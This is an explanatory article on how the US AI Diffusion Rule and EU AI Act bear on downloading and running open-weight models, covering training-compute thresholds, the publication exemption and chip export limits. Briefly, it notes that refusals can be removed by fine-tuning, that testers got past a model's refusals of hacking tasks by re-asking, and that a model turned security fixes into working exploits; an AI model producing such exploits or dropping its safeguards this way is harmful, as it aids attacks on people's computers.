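# Running Downloaded AI Models Under the US AI Diffusion Rule and the EU AI Act

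## Open weights, local inference and the points where law can apply

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a suitable computer can then download and run it without an account, a subscription or any contact with the developer. The US AI Diffusion Rule and the EU AI Act are often mentioned as controls on advanced AI of this kind. The Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May, was an export control on advanced chips and the weights of certain models. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, with duties for companies that put models on the market and for some of the people who use them. Under both, most duties fall on someone other than the person who runs a downloaded model.

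### What the developer publishes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word, and produces its answer one token at a time by multiplying and adding stored numbers called model weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. Someone who has the weights, the architecture (the operations and their order) and some code to carry it out has everything needed to run the model. Running the model is called inference.

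Developers usually don't release the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the description of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate term than "open-source".

A closed-weight model runs only on machines that its developer controls or approves. Users reach it through a website or programming interface run by an operator who can log, filter or refuse each request, or close the user's account. People who download an open-weight model can run it without such an operator. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report to the president by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, names three consequences of publishing weights: other people can modify the model, the developer can no longer control it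 or see what users do with it, and users can run it on their own computing resources.

Modification matters for safety because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so a user can remove it with a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, and share the altered copy. Sometimes users can get past refusals without fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers got past this by asking again. The paper also lists reasons people want open weights: private data stays private, the only running cost is computing, and no provider can change or retire a model that a business depends on.

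### What it takes to run one

Local inference means running a model on hardware that the user owns or controls, with no model company in between. The main obstacle is memory, which has to hold the model's weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, called quantization, reduces that to about 35 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

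Open-weight models now range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). Small ones can run on an ordinary computer. Google designed one 12-billion-parameter model for laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory (Ars Technica, *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model*, 2026). Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes (Faisal, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026).

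Anyone can download Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, but few can run it on their own equipment. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that do AI arithmetic). The minimum in vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for a widely used program that runs models, is eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips. That is far beyond a home but well within reach of a company or a university, and anyone else can rent the machines.

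### How far open models trail

AISI tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, and got about as far on the networks as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated in July 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

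It isn't clear whether the gap has kept shrinking. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October the research group Epoch AI put the successor model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of cyber capability (*Open-weight models*). The two groups use different tests, so their figures don't form a single trend.

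The lag is shorter for general ability, averaging four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on 3 December and found the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Raschka adds that laboratories may have had private models at those levels sooner, which would make the true lag longer.

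These figures are all for models that need a data centre. Models that fit on a gaming PC are weaker, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier models of the day within a year.

### One model from training to use

Inkling 2 Mini makes a convenient example because its whole path, from a company's servers to a passenger's laptop, is short and recent.

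The first point where law can apply is training, which involves the developer, Thinking Machines Lab, and whoever supplies its chips and data centres. A law could require them to report large training runs, keep records of the data, test the model for dangerous abilities or guard the weights against theft. These requirements are fairly practical because training an advanced model takes so much money and equipment that few organisations do it. They are less practical when the developer is abroad. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. American or European law would need a way to enforce its requirements on a company in China.

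The next point where law can apply is release. Thinking Machines Lab published the weights on 20 November 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use and modification. At release, a law could require test results, documentation or official permission, or forbid publication altogether. Later demands on the developer can achieve less, because the company can't recall copies already in circulation, and an order to fix or withdraw the model would apply only to the versions it still holds.

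The file then needs a host. For Inkling 2 Mini, as for most open models, that is Hugging Face, an American platform with more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia, the chip company that Huang runs, agreed to buy the platform in September 2026. A platform of that size is an obvious place for a law to apply. A government could order it to take models down, block certain countries, check who is downloading or keep records. But hosting is easy to replace. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file directly with one another, so there is no central host to receive an order. NTIA also observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, so takedown requests are more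 likely to work against Kimi K3 than against Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough for a memory stick at about 20 gigabytes, according to 葉 (2026) in *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算*.

The download is the first point at which the user acts. A law could treat it as acquiring a controlled item and require a permit, or treat a download from another country as an export by whoever made the file available. Ordinarily, the user instead encounters a private licence. Some developers forbid particular uses or limit commercial ones. A user who ignores these terms may breach the licence, but that is a matter between the user and the developer. NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

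Once a user has downloaded a model, running it depends little on anyone else. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model did so in mid-air. A company that runs a large model on its own servers is similarly independent. vLLM's sample code for Kimi K3 sends questions to "localhost", the standard name for the machine the program is already running on, and has the word "EMPTY" where a closed service would require a key identifying the paying customer. A law could in principle require users to register, keep logs or run only approved models, but officials would have trouble finding those users. They would have to inspect private computers or oblige the makers of chips and operating systems to monitor use.

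Rented hardware is a partial exception. The user still chooses the model and controls the software, but a cloud company owns the machine, takes payment and knows who its customer is. Lawmakers can therefore impose requirements on the cloud company that would be practically impossible to enforce against a laptop owner.

The number of people who run models locally is unknown. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, showing that the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel could count those requests because they passed through its service over the internet. Such figures don't include models that people run on their own laptops.

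Last, the user does something with the output. The law can apply more easily here, because there may be a victim, a publication or a decision about somebody. Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Breaking into a stranger's computer with one of those attacks is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the code. A law can also set conditions for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and require the employer to meet them wherever the model runs.

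### Why compute thresholds miss the user

Both the US rule and the EU Act sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The usual estimates are simple enough to do by hand. To process one token, a model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so with *N* parameters:

**inference ≈ 2 × *N* operations per token**

Training costs more, since after each prediction the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust every weight, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and for a model trained on *D* tokens:

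**training ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* operations**

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Running the model takes 2 × (7 × 10^10) = 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. A user's machine generating 50 tokens a second continuously performs 7 × 10^12 operations a second and would need roughly 450 years to reach 10^23 operations.

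The EU's 10^23 is the lowest figure in the two laws. The EU also uses 10^25, and the US uses 10^26. At the same pace, reaching 10^26 would take about 450,000 years.

The estimate is rough. It leaves out some of the computation that long inputs require, and a computer processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer. Someone who feeds in documents all day might therefore run twenty times as many operations, but would still need more than twenty years. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2.1 × 10^11 operations per token. That is about 50% more than the 70-billion-parameter model, although Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters to hold in memory.

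In any case the comparison is hypothetical, because the legal thresholds count only the compute used to train a model. That figure is the same for every copy and doesn't rise when people ask the model questions. If the thresholds counted use, the big hosting services would reach them first. A company serving the 70-billion-parameter model to a million users at once, each at 50 tokens a second, would pass 10^23 operations in about four hours. Fine-tuning is different because it is further training. A user who fine-tunes a model repeats the first step of the chain on a small scale.

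### What "unregulated" means here

Here, "unregulated" local inference means only that running the model requires no licence or registration and triggers no duty. Other law may still govern what the user does with the model.

A practical way to test whether a law regulates local inference is to keep the person, the machine and the model fixed and change only the purpose. Suppose someone uses a downloaded model to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings, and then uses the same model to plan a holiday. Only the first use is illegal, and it is illegal because it is fraud, so running the model was unregulated both times. If the law instead required a permit to load those weights, the person would need one even to plan the holiday, and local inference would be regulated. For this test, duties on the developer don't count as regulating local inference, even when they change which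 models are available to download, and neither do the terms of a private licence.

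## The January 2025 US control on model weights and its exemption for published models

The Diffusion Rule was an export control, so it regulated sending model weights to someone else. A person who lawfully had the weights needed no licence to run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Because this came before the compliance deadline, no company ever had to apply for a licence under the control on weights.

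Even while it stood, the control did not cover the models that most people run at home, because BIS exempted any weights that a developer had published. BIS also exempted most private modifications of published weights and some closed models that open models had surpassed.

### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. An exporter must first determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this generally means everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and certain items made abroad with American technology. An item outside that scope carries no obligations under the EAR, however powerful it is.

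If the item is within scope, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and shows which destinations require a licence. The recipient's identity or plans can also trigger a licence requirement. BIS gave model weights the number 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy. BIS normally grants the licence under a presumption of approval and refuses it under a presumption of denial. Sometimes a licence exception lets the exporter proceed without applying if certain conditions are met.

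Emailing a controlled file from Texas to Brazil is an export, and so is flying there with the file on a laptop. Sending it on from Brazil to Argentina is a reexport. Passing it to a different user inside Brazil is an in-country transfer. The EAR can require a licence for any of these.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* A university in Boston that gives controlled technology to a visiting researcher from India needs any licence that sending it to India would require. For someone who has had more than one nationality, the Bureau's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) use the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents and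 people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt.

The deemed export rules could have caused trouble for American AI laboratories, which employ many people from abroad. These rules cover technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program, and BIS had classified weights as technology. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided most of the problem by waiving the licence for "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or a listed ally. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the regulatory text containing the waiver. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could work with controlled weights, but a visiting student from China might have needed a licence.

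### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless one of its exclusions applied. The count included the original training and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. BIS explained the calculation in a technical note, using the same 6 × *N* × *D* estimate as in the previous section. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

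BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability. It called the proxy reasonable, citing research that found performance rises with compute for a given architecture, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 partly because a lower one would have been futile, since weights below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers were offering similar models. Government experts also expected models at 10^26 to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

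A developer might have tried to stay under the threshold by training a large model and then using its output to train a smaller one. The entry had a provision against this, which applied when more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train that other model.

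Suppose a company trains a private teacher model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. It then trains a small model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 40% of them on the teacher's private output. The small model's official total is at least 1.05 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold even though neither training run does so alone. If the teacher had been an open-weight model, its training would not have counted, and the total would have been 1.5 × 10^25 plus the operations used to generate the data.

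### Who could receive controlled weights

For weights that met the definition, the rule required a licence to every destination in the world, Canada and Britain included. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside a list of favoured countries. (One passage of the preamble applies that presumption to every application, but the regulation itself is narrower.)

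BIS thought such strict controls necessary because the effects of a single leak could be permanent. Anyone can copy a file of weights with ordinary equipment, so after one diversion the government would be unlikely to stop further copying. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains an advanced model's weights and could then have permanent access to the model's full abilities. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Someone with only the architecture and the code would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own weights.

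The favoured list had the United States and eighteen others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on it. A company headquartered in one of these places could receive controlled weights without a licence under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It could also keep them in a third country, except Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

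The exception came with security conditions, which BIS would have enforced from January 2026. The company had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, vet staff who could enter the data centre unescorted, and limit how fast information could leave through each connection to the model. If a connection's normal output rate was high enough to transfer all the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface secured against extraction.

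So an American developer couldn't normally send a controlled model's weights to a customer in Poland or India. It could still let the customer use the model over the internet, since BIS imposed no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. The rule was about where the weights were and who held them. (The same rule also put limits on advanced chips and on renting them out for training.)

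### Weights made outside the United States

BIS extended the control to foreign developers through the chips they used. The foreign direct product rule in American export law brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if certain American technology went into producing it. The Diffusion Rule added a version for weights. If a developer trained a model abroad with 10^26 or more operations, using advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, wherever they were being sent.

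A French company that trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips, and did not publish the weights, would have needed US permission to send them to a customer in Brazil. Under the text of the rule, it would have needed the licence exception, with all its security conditions, even to give them to another company in Paris. BIS argued that the danger was the same wherever the training took place, and that many foreign developers of advanced models were using chips produced with American technology.

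In principle, a Chinese company that had trained on covered chips was in the same position, although it's hard to see how BIS would have policed a transfer of files between two firms in Shanghai. Publishing the weights freed both French and Chinese developers from the control, because the exemption for published models applied regardless of nationality.

### What counted as published

A note to the entry excluded weights that had been "published" as defined in section 734.7 of the EAR. According to the government's online copy of that section (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), technology or software is published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at a conference, and posting on a publicly accessible website.

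The definition has no limit on size or capability and doesn't require the developer to notify anyone. A laboratory that had trained a model with 10^27 operations could have posted the weights on Hugging Face without asking BIS, and the weights would then have been outside the EAR for the laboratory, the platform and everyone who downloaded them. BIS wrote in the preamble that it was allowing publication without a licence. It also exempted the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code from all the conditions for approved foreign data centres.

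Oddly, the laboratory would need a licence, which BIS would presume to refuse, to send the same weights privately to one company in India, but it would need no licence to publish them to everyone, including people in China and Iran. The EAR treat other technical knowledge in the same way, so an engineer may publish a design in an open journal that they could not have sent confidentially to a foreign firm. That makes more sense for knowledge that companies keep secret for commercial reasons, since a firm seldom publishes its best design merely to avoid paperwork, whereas several AI developers choose to publish their best models.

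Inkling 2 Mini, the laptop model from the previous section, would be easy to classify as published if the rule were still in force, because its Apache licence lets anyone share the file. Other releases would have been harder to classify. Some developers release weights only to researchers they approve, on condition that the researchers don't share them. Those weights would probably not have qualified as published, because the terms restrict further dissemination. A term that forbids a particular use is different, because it leaves people free to share the file. Section 734.7 has no provision on whether a stolen file counts as published once it has spread widely online, but the word "intentional" in the data-centre conditions suggests that BIS had only deliberate releases in mind.

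### How an open release could free a closed model

BIS also excluded some closed models because of what other developers had published. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was available for free. The control therefore did not cover a model's weights if the developer had used fewer training operations than the number needed to match the most advanced published model. That number assumed the most efficient published training methods, and a match meant equal capability on a combination of widely used benchmarks.

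The compute threshold for control could therefore rise with each open release. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's summary, describes the scale as floating upwards. BIS specified that the threshold should not fall as better training methods reduced the compute needed to match a given model. Otherwise, new research could have put an existing model back under control.

In a hypothetical example, two companies have closed models, Alder and Beech, trained with 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26 operations. A developer could match the best open model with 6 × 10^25 operations. That is below the basic threshold of 10^26, so the open model would have had no effect, and both closed models would have been controlled.

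Then a third company publishes Cedar, a much stronger model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer using the best published methods could match it with only 2 × 10^26, so that figure becomes the new floor.

| Invented model | Training operations | Status before Cedar's release | Status after Cedar's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (closed) | 1.6 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free, since it is below 2 × 10^26 |
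| Beech (closed) | 2.4 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
| Cedar (open) | 3 × 10^26 | Controlled while unpublished | Free, since it is published |

Alder's owner can now send the model's weights anywhere without a licence under 4E091, even though the model has not changed. Beech stays under control even though its training used less compute than Cedar's, because the floor depends on the compute needed to match Cedar, not the compute Cedar actually used. If someone later publishes a method that would match Cedar with half the operations, the floor stays at 2 × 10^26 and Alder's weights still need no licence under 4E091.

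An exporter could determine a model's status itself, relying on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. The exporter could also ask BIS for a ruling.

The exclusion was flawed because BIS justified it by saying that the freed models would be weaker than the best open one, but the legal test compared the number of operations used in training. Suppose Alder's developer has private training methods that make its model better than Cedar despite the smaller budget. Alder would then be well worth stealing, but the rule would still free it. The rule would also control Beech even if it were poorly made and performed worse than Cedar. BIS almost certainly knew of the problem, because elsewhere in the preamble it observed that closed developers' proprietary advances let them get more capability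 from the same computational resources.

The other consequence was that BIS did not fully control its own threshold. Any developer, including the Chinese companies that now release most of the capable open models, could raise it by publishing a good enough model. If the rule had survived and open models had kept trailing closed ones by about four months, Epoch AI's average for 2026, many closed models might have spent less than a year under control. This is only a rough guess, because the exact period would have depended on compute as well as capability.

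### Copies that stayed controlled and copies that didn't

People often quantize or fine-tune a large model before they use it. The legal status of the altered copy under 4E091 depended on where it came from.

If someone quantizes a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations from 16 bits to 4, and no open model is near it, the copy is still a set of parameters for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, because rounding the numbers doesn't reduce the compute that produced them. Fine-tuning can only add to the count. BIS specified in a note that covered foreign-made weights remained covered after fine-tuning, quantization or other changes. It also explained in the preamble that a developer couldn't avoid the control by doing the extra training on hardware that wasn't covered. Without these provisions, a foreign company could have fine-tuned a model for a few hours on ordinary chips and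 argued that the result was a new, uncontrolled product.

BIS also exempted models derived from published ones, up to a limit on the additional training, because it recognised that users often need to fine-tune open models. Someone who fine-tunes an open model on private data and keeps the result to themselves has unpublished weights. Without the exemption, those weights could have been controlled if the original model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, even though the original was not controlled.

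The official text gives two figures for that limit. The preamble, which explains the rule, gives 2 × 10^25 operations. The entry on the Commerce Control List gives 2.5 × 10^25, which is the figure with legal force. In both places, the limit is the higher of the stated figure and 25% of the operations "defined in Note 2". The cross-reference isn't perfectly clear, because the entry has both a technical note 2, which defines an operation, and a note 2 that sets the rising floor. The floor seems the better reading. A quarter of 10^26 is exactly 2.5 × 10^25, so the 25% figure would exceed the fixed one as soon as the floor rose above the basic threshold of 10^26. After Cedar's release, for instance, the limit would be a quarter of 2 × 10^26, or 5 × 10^25.

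No home user would have come close to using up the basic allowance for further training. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, and the allowance was roughly 600,000 times that. Quantization often needs no training. The limit mattered only to companies that used an open model as the starting point for a large training run.

Even that company might not have been affected, because exceeding the allowance didn't by itself bring a model under the control. The combined total also had to reach 10^26 and exceed the floor.

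### How close open models were in January 2025

BIS wrote that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It didn't name the models closest to that threshold, but developers had published enough detail to estimate their training compute. The closest was probably Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, trained on about 9 trillion tokens, took around 1.8 × 10^25.

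DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released a few weeks before the rule, was much further below the threshold. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one thirtieth of the threshold. It was still among the strongest open models of the time, which illustrates that training compute is only a rough guide to capability.

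The exemption for published weights therefore had almost no immediate effect and was aimed at future models. Without it, every open model that BIS knew of would still have been outside the control, because each was trained with too little computation. A company building on Llama 3.1 405B would have had to add more than 6.2 × 10^25 operations, over one and a half times what Meta had used, before its private version reached the 10^26 threshold.

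### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS reasoned that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better, secret methods. It also said that open weights had benefits a closed service couldn't provide as widely. Small independent groups could study a model's safety and develop defences, for example against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that the large laboratories lacked the expertise for, and BIS noted that many of the leading translation applications came from small firms using open models. Governments and outside researchers could examine the risks for themselves. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

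The two qualifiers are important because most of the case for controlling closed weights also applies to open ones. A terrorist group that downloads a model has it just as permanently as one that steals it, and can remove the safeguards at least as easily. BIS didn't deny this, but it treated open models differently because they were less capable and because sharing them had benefits. The capability gap existed in January 2025 but could change.

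BIS drew on NTIA's July 2024 report in taking this position, and cited it twice. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order on AI the previous autumn. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to leave publication unrestricted for now, collect evidence about the risks, and be ready to act if the evidence warranted it. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS likewise promised that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if greater risks emerged.

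The rule included no mechanism for keeping that promise. It set no compute level or dangerous-capability test result at which the exemption for published weights would lapse or BIS would have to review it. An open release trained with more than 10^26 operations would have been exempt automatically, and would probably have freed some closed models from the control as well. To respond, BIS would have had to write a new rule, and the weights would have been on thousands of computers by the time it took effect. This approach can be defended as giving researchers and businesses certainty, but as a way of monitoring risk it depended entirely on officials acting before a release, and developers had no duty to tell them one was coming.

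### The older exclusion for published technology

The exemption comes from a section of the EAR, dating from March 1996, that excludes published information and software. The note to 4E091 applied that section to model weights. The current definition of "published" comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), part of a wider effort to make the controls simpler for exporters.

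Free speech is a large part of the background to the exemption. Under the First Amendment, a requirement to get official permission before publishing is a prior restraint, and courts seldom accept the government's reasons for one. Export regulators had long made some allowance for this. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) treats a government right to review research and withhold permission to publish as a special national security control, which applied only to researchers who accepted it as a condition of their government funding.

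The conflict reached the courts in the 1990s over encryption. The government required a licence to put strong encryption code on the internet, though anyone could print the same code in a book and send it abroad. Under BIS's current rules, printed encryption source code is still outside the EAR, but an electronic copy isn't automatically so. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas.

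Neither case settles the legal status of model weights. People don't read a model's 405 billion numbers to learn a colleague's ideas, as programmers can with source code, so a government lawyer would argue that weights are closer to a machine part than to an essay. The other side would answer that AI researchers share their results by publishing weights, and that other scientists learn a great deal from examining them.

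BIS has twice decided that publishing something isn't enough to free it from export control. Section 734.7 keeps some published encryption software under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Since 2020 it has also kept control of online files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The rule on gun files is an awkward precedent for the view that published weights are beyond the reach of export law, because weights are also files that people download and machines execute. BIS's regulations also state that they describe how far the government has used its legal authority, and don't define the limits of that authority. An exemption of this kind is therefore a policy that BIS can change, subject to court rulings.

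If BIS had added a third exception, for published weights above some threshold, it would mainly have burdened developers and hosts such as Hugging Face, who would have needed licences to offer the files to people abroad. Americans who already had the weights could have kept running them at home for any lawful purpose without a licence, but would have needed one to email the file to a friend in Warsaw or take it there on a laptop.

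## How the same rule treated chips and rented computing used to run models

The Diffusion Rule did not restrict published weights, so it could have limited local inference only by restricting hardware. It required a licence to export data-centre chips to any country. But BIS aimed the requirement at large training clusters, and in most countries its exceptions allowed a buyer far more computing power than running an open model requires. Chinese buyers normally couldn't get these chips, though they could still get gaming cards.

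### How BIS measured a chip

The chips in question fall under ECCN 3A090, an entry that BIS had simplified in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The entry rates each chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number**

A chip's rating is the highest TPP it achieves at any number size. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of the period, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number has half the bits, so the TPP is the same.

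The worldwide licence requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had 5.92 or more TPP per square millimetre, so that a manufacturer could not avoid the requirement by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones.

### Three groups of countries

BIS already required licences to send these chips to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and a further group that included Vietnam and the Gulf states. The Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to all other countries, then relaxed it depending on where the buyer was based.

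Companies from the eighteen allies on the favoured list could buy the chips without a licence if they signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, rent them to such companies for training controlled models, or use them in ways that export law forbids. The certificate had no terms about running models. According to the regulatory text in AGORA, the seller had to report it to BIS only if the buyer's chips reached a total TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this, almost accurately, as "no restrictions".

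BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other embargoed countries, whatever the quantity. A company with a Chinese parent counted as Chinese wherever it was located.

Most of the world was in the middle tier, including India, Poland, Brazil and Switzerland. BIS would presume approval for each licence until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse. A government could double its country's allocation by signing a security agreement with the United States.

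### The yearly allowance of about 1,700 chips

Under an exception called Low Processing Performance, each buyer in the middle tier could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million every calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which matches the figure the White House published. These orders didn't count against the country's allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be this small.

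BIS described the allowance as well below what it takes to train the most advanced models. A rough calculation supports this. Running at 40% of their peak speed, which is typical for training, 1,700 H100s would take about 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations. A buyer who took the full allowance every January and ran all the chips together would still need more than two and a half years.

Used for inference, the same chips could serve about 24,000 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each. This assumes that they run the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, at 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, and achieve only 10% of their capacity because generating text uses chips less efficiently. They would then produce about 1.2 million tokens a second in total.

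A small firm would need a small part of the yearly allowance. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, more than four times what that model takes up at 16 bits, and would use about 0.5% of the allowance. Moonshot's recommended cluster of 64 accelerators for Kimi K3 would use about 4% if each had the H100's rating. Newer chips have higher ratings, but 64 chips with four times the H100's rating would use about 15%.

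The allowance was less convenient than its size suggests. The seller had to get a certificate from the buyer and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. BIS also excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. A small firm in Warsaw would probably have preferred to buy its server from a Polish dealer, who could install and repair it. That sale would have needed a licence, though BIS would have presumed approval while Poland's allocation lasted. To use the allowance, the firm would have had to order directly from a seller abroad.

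There also appears to be a drafting mistake. The preamble and the exception's own text both made it available everywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. But another section of the regulations listed the only exceptions exporters could use for advanced chips going to certain countries, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and omitted this one. A cautious exporter might have applied for a licence anyway.

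### Gaming cards

Many people who run models at home use a gaming graphics card. A note to the chip entry excludes chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and weren't designed or marketed for data centres. This exclusion applies to nearly every gaming card. The exceptions in January 2025 were Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, and the new RTX 5090, at about 6,700.

BIS also widened an existing exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, to cover every country except China and the other embargoed ones. Exporters could use it for chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres, with no yearly limit and without notifying BIS. Without this change, an RTX 4090 shipped to a gamer in Warsaw would have faced the same licence requirement as an H100.

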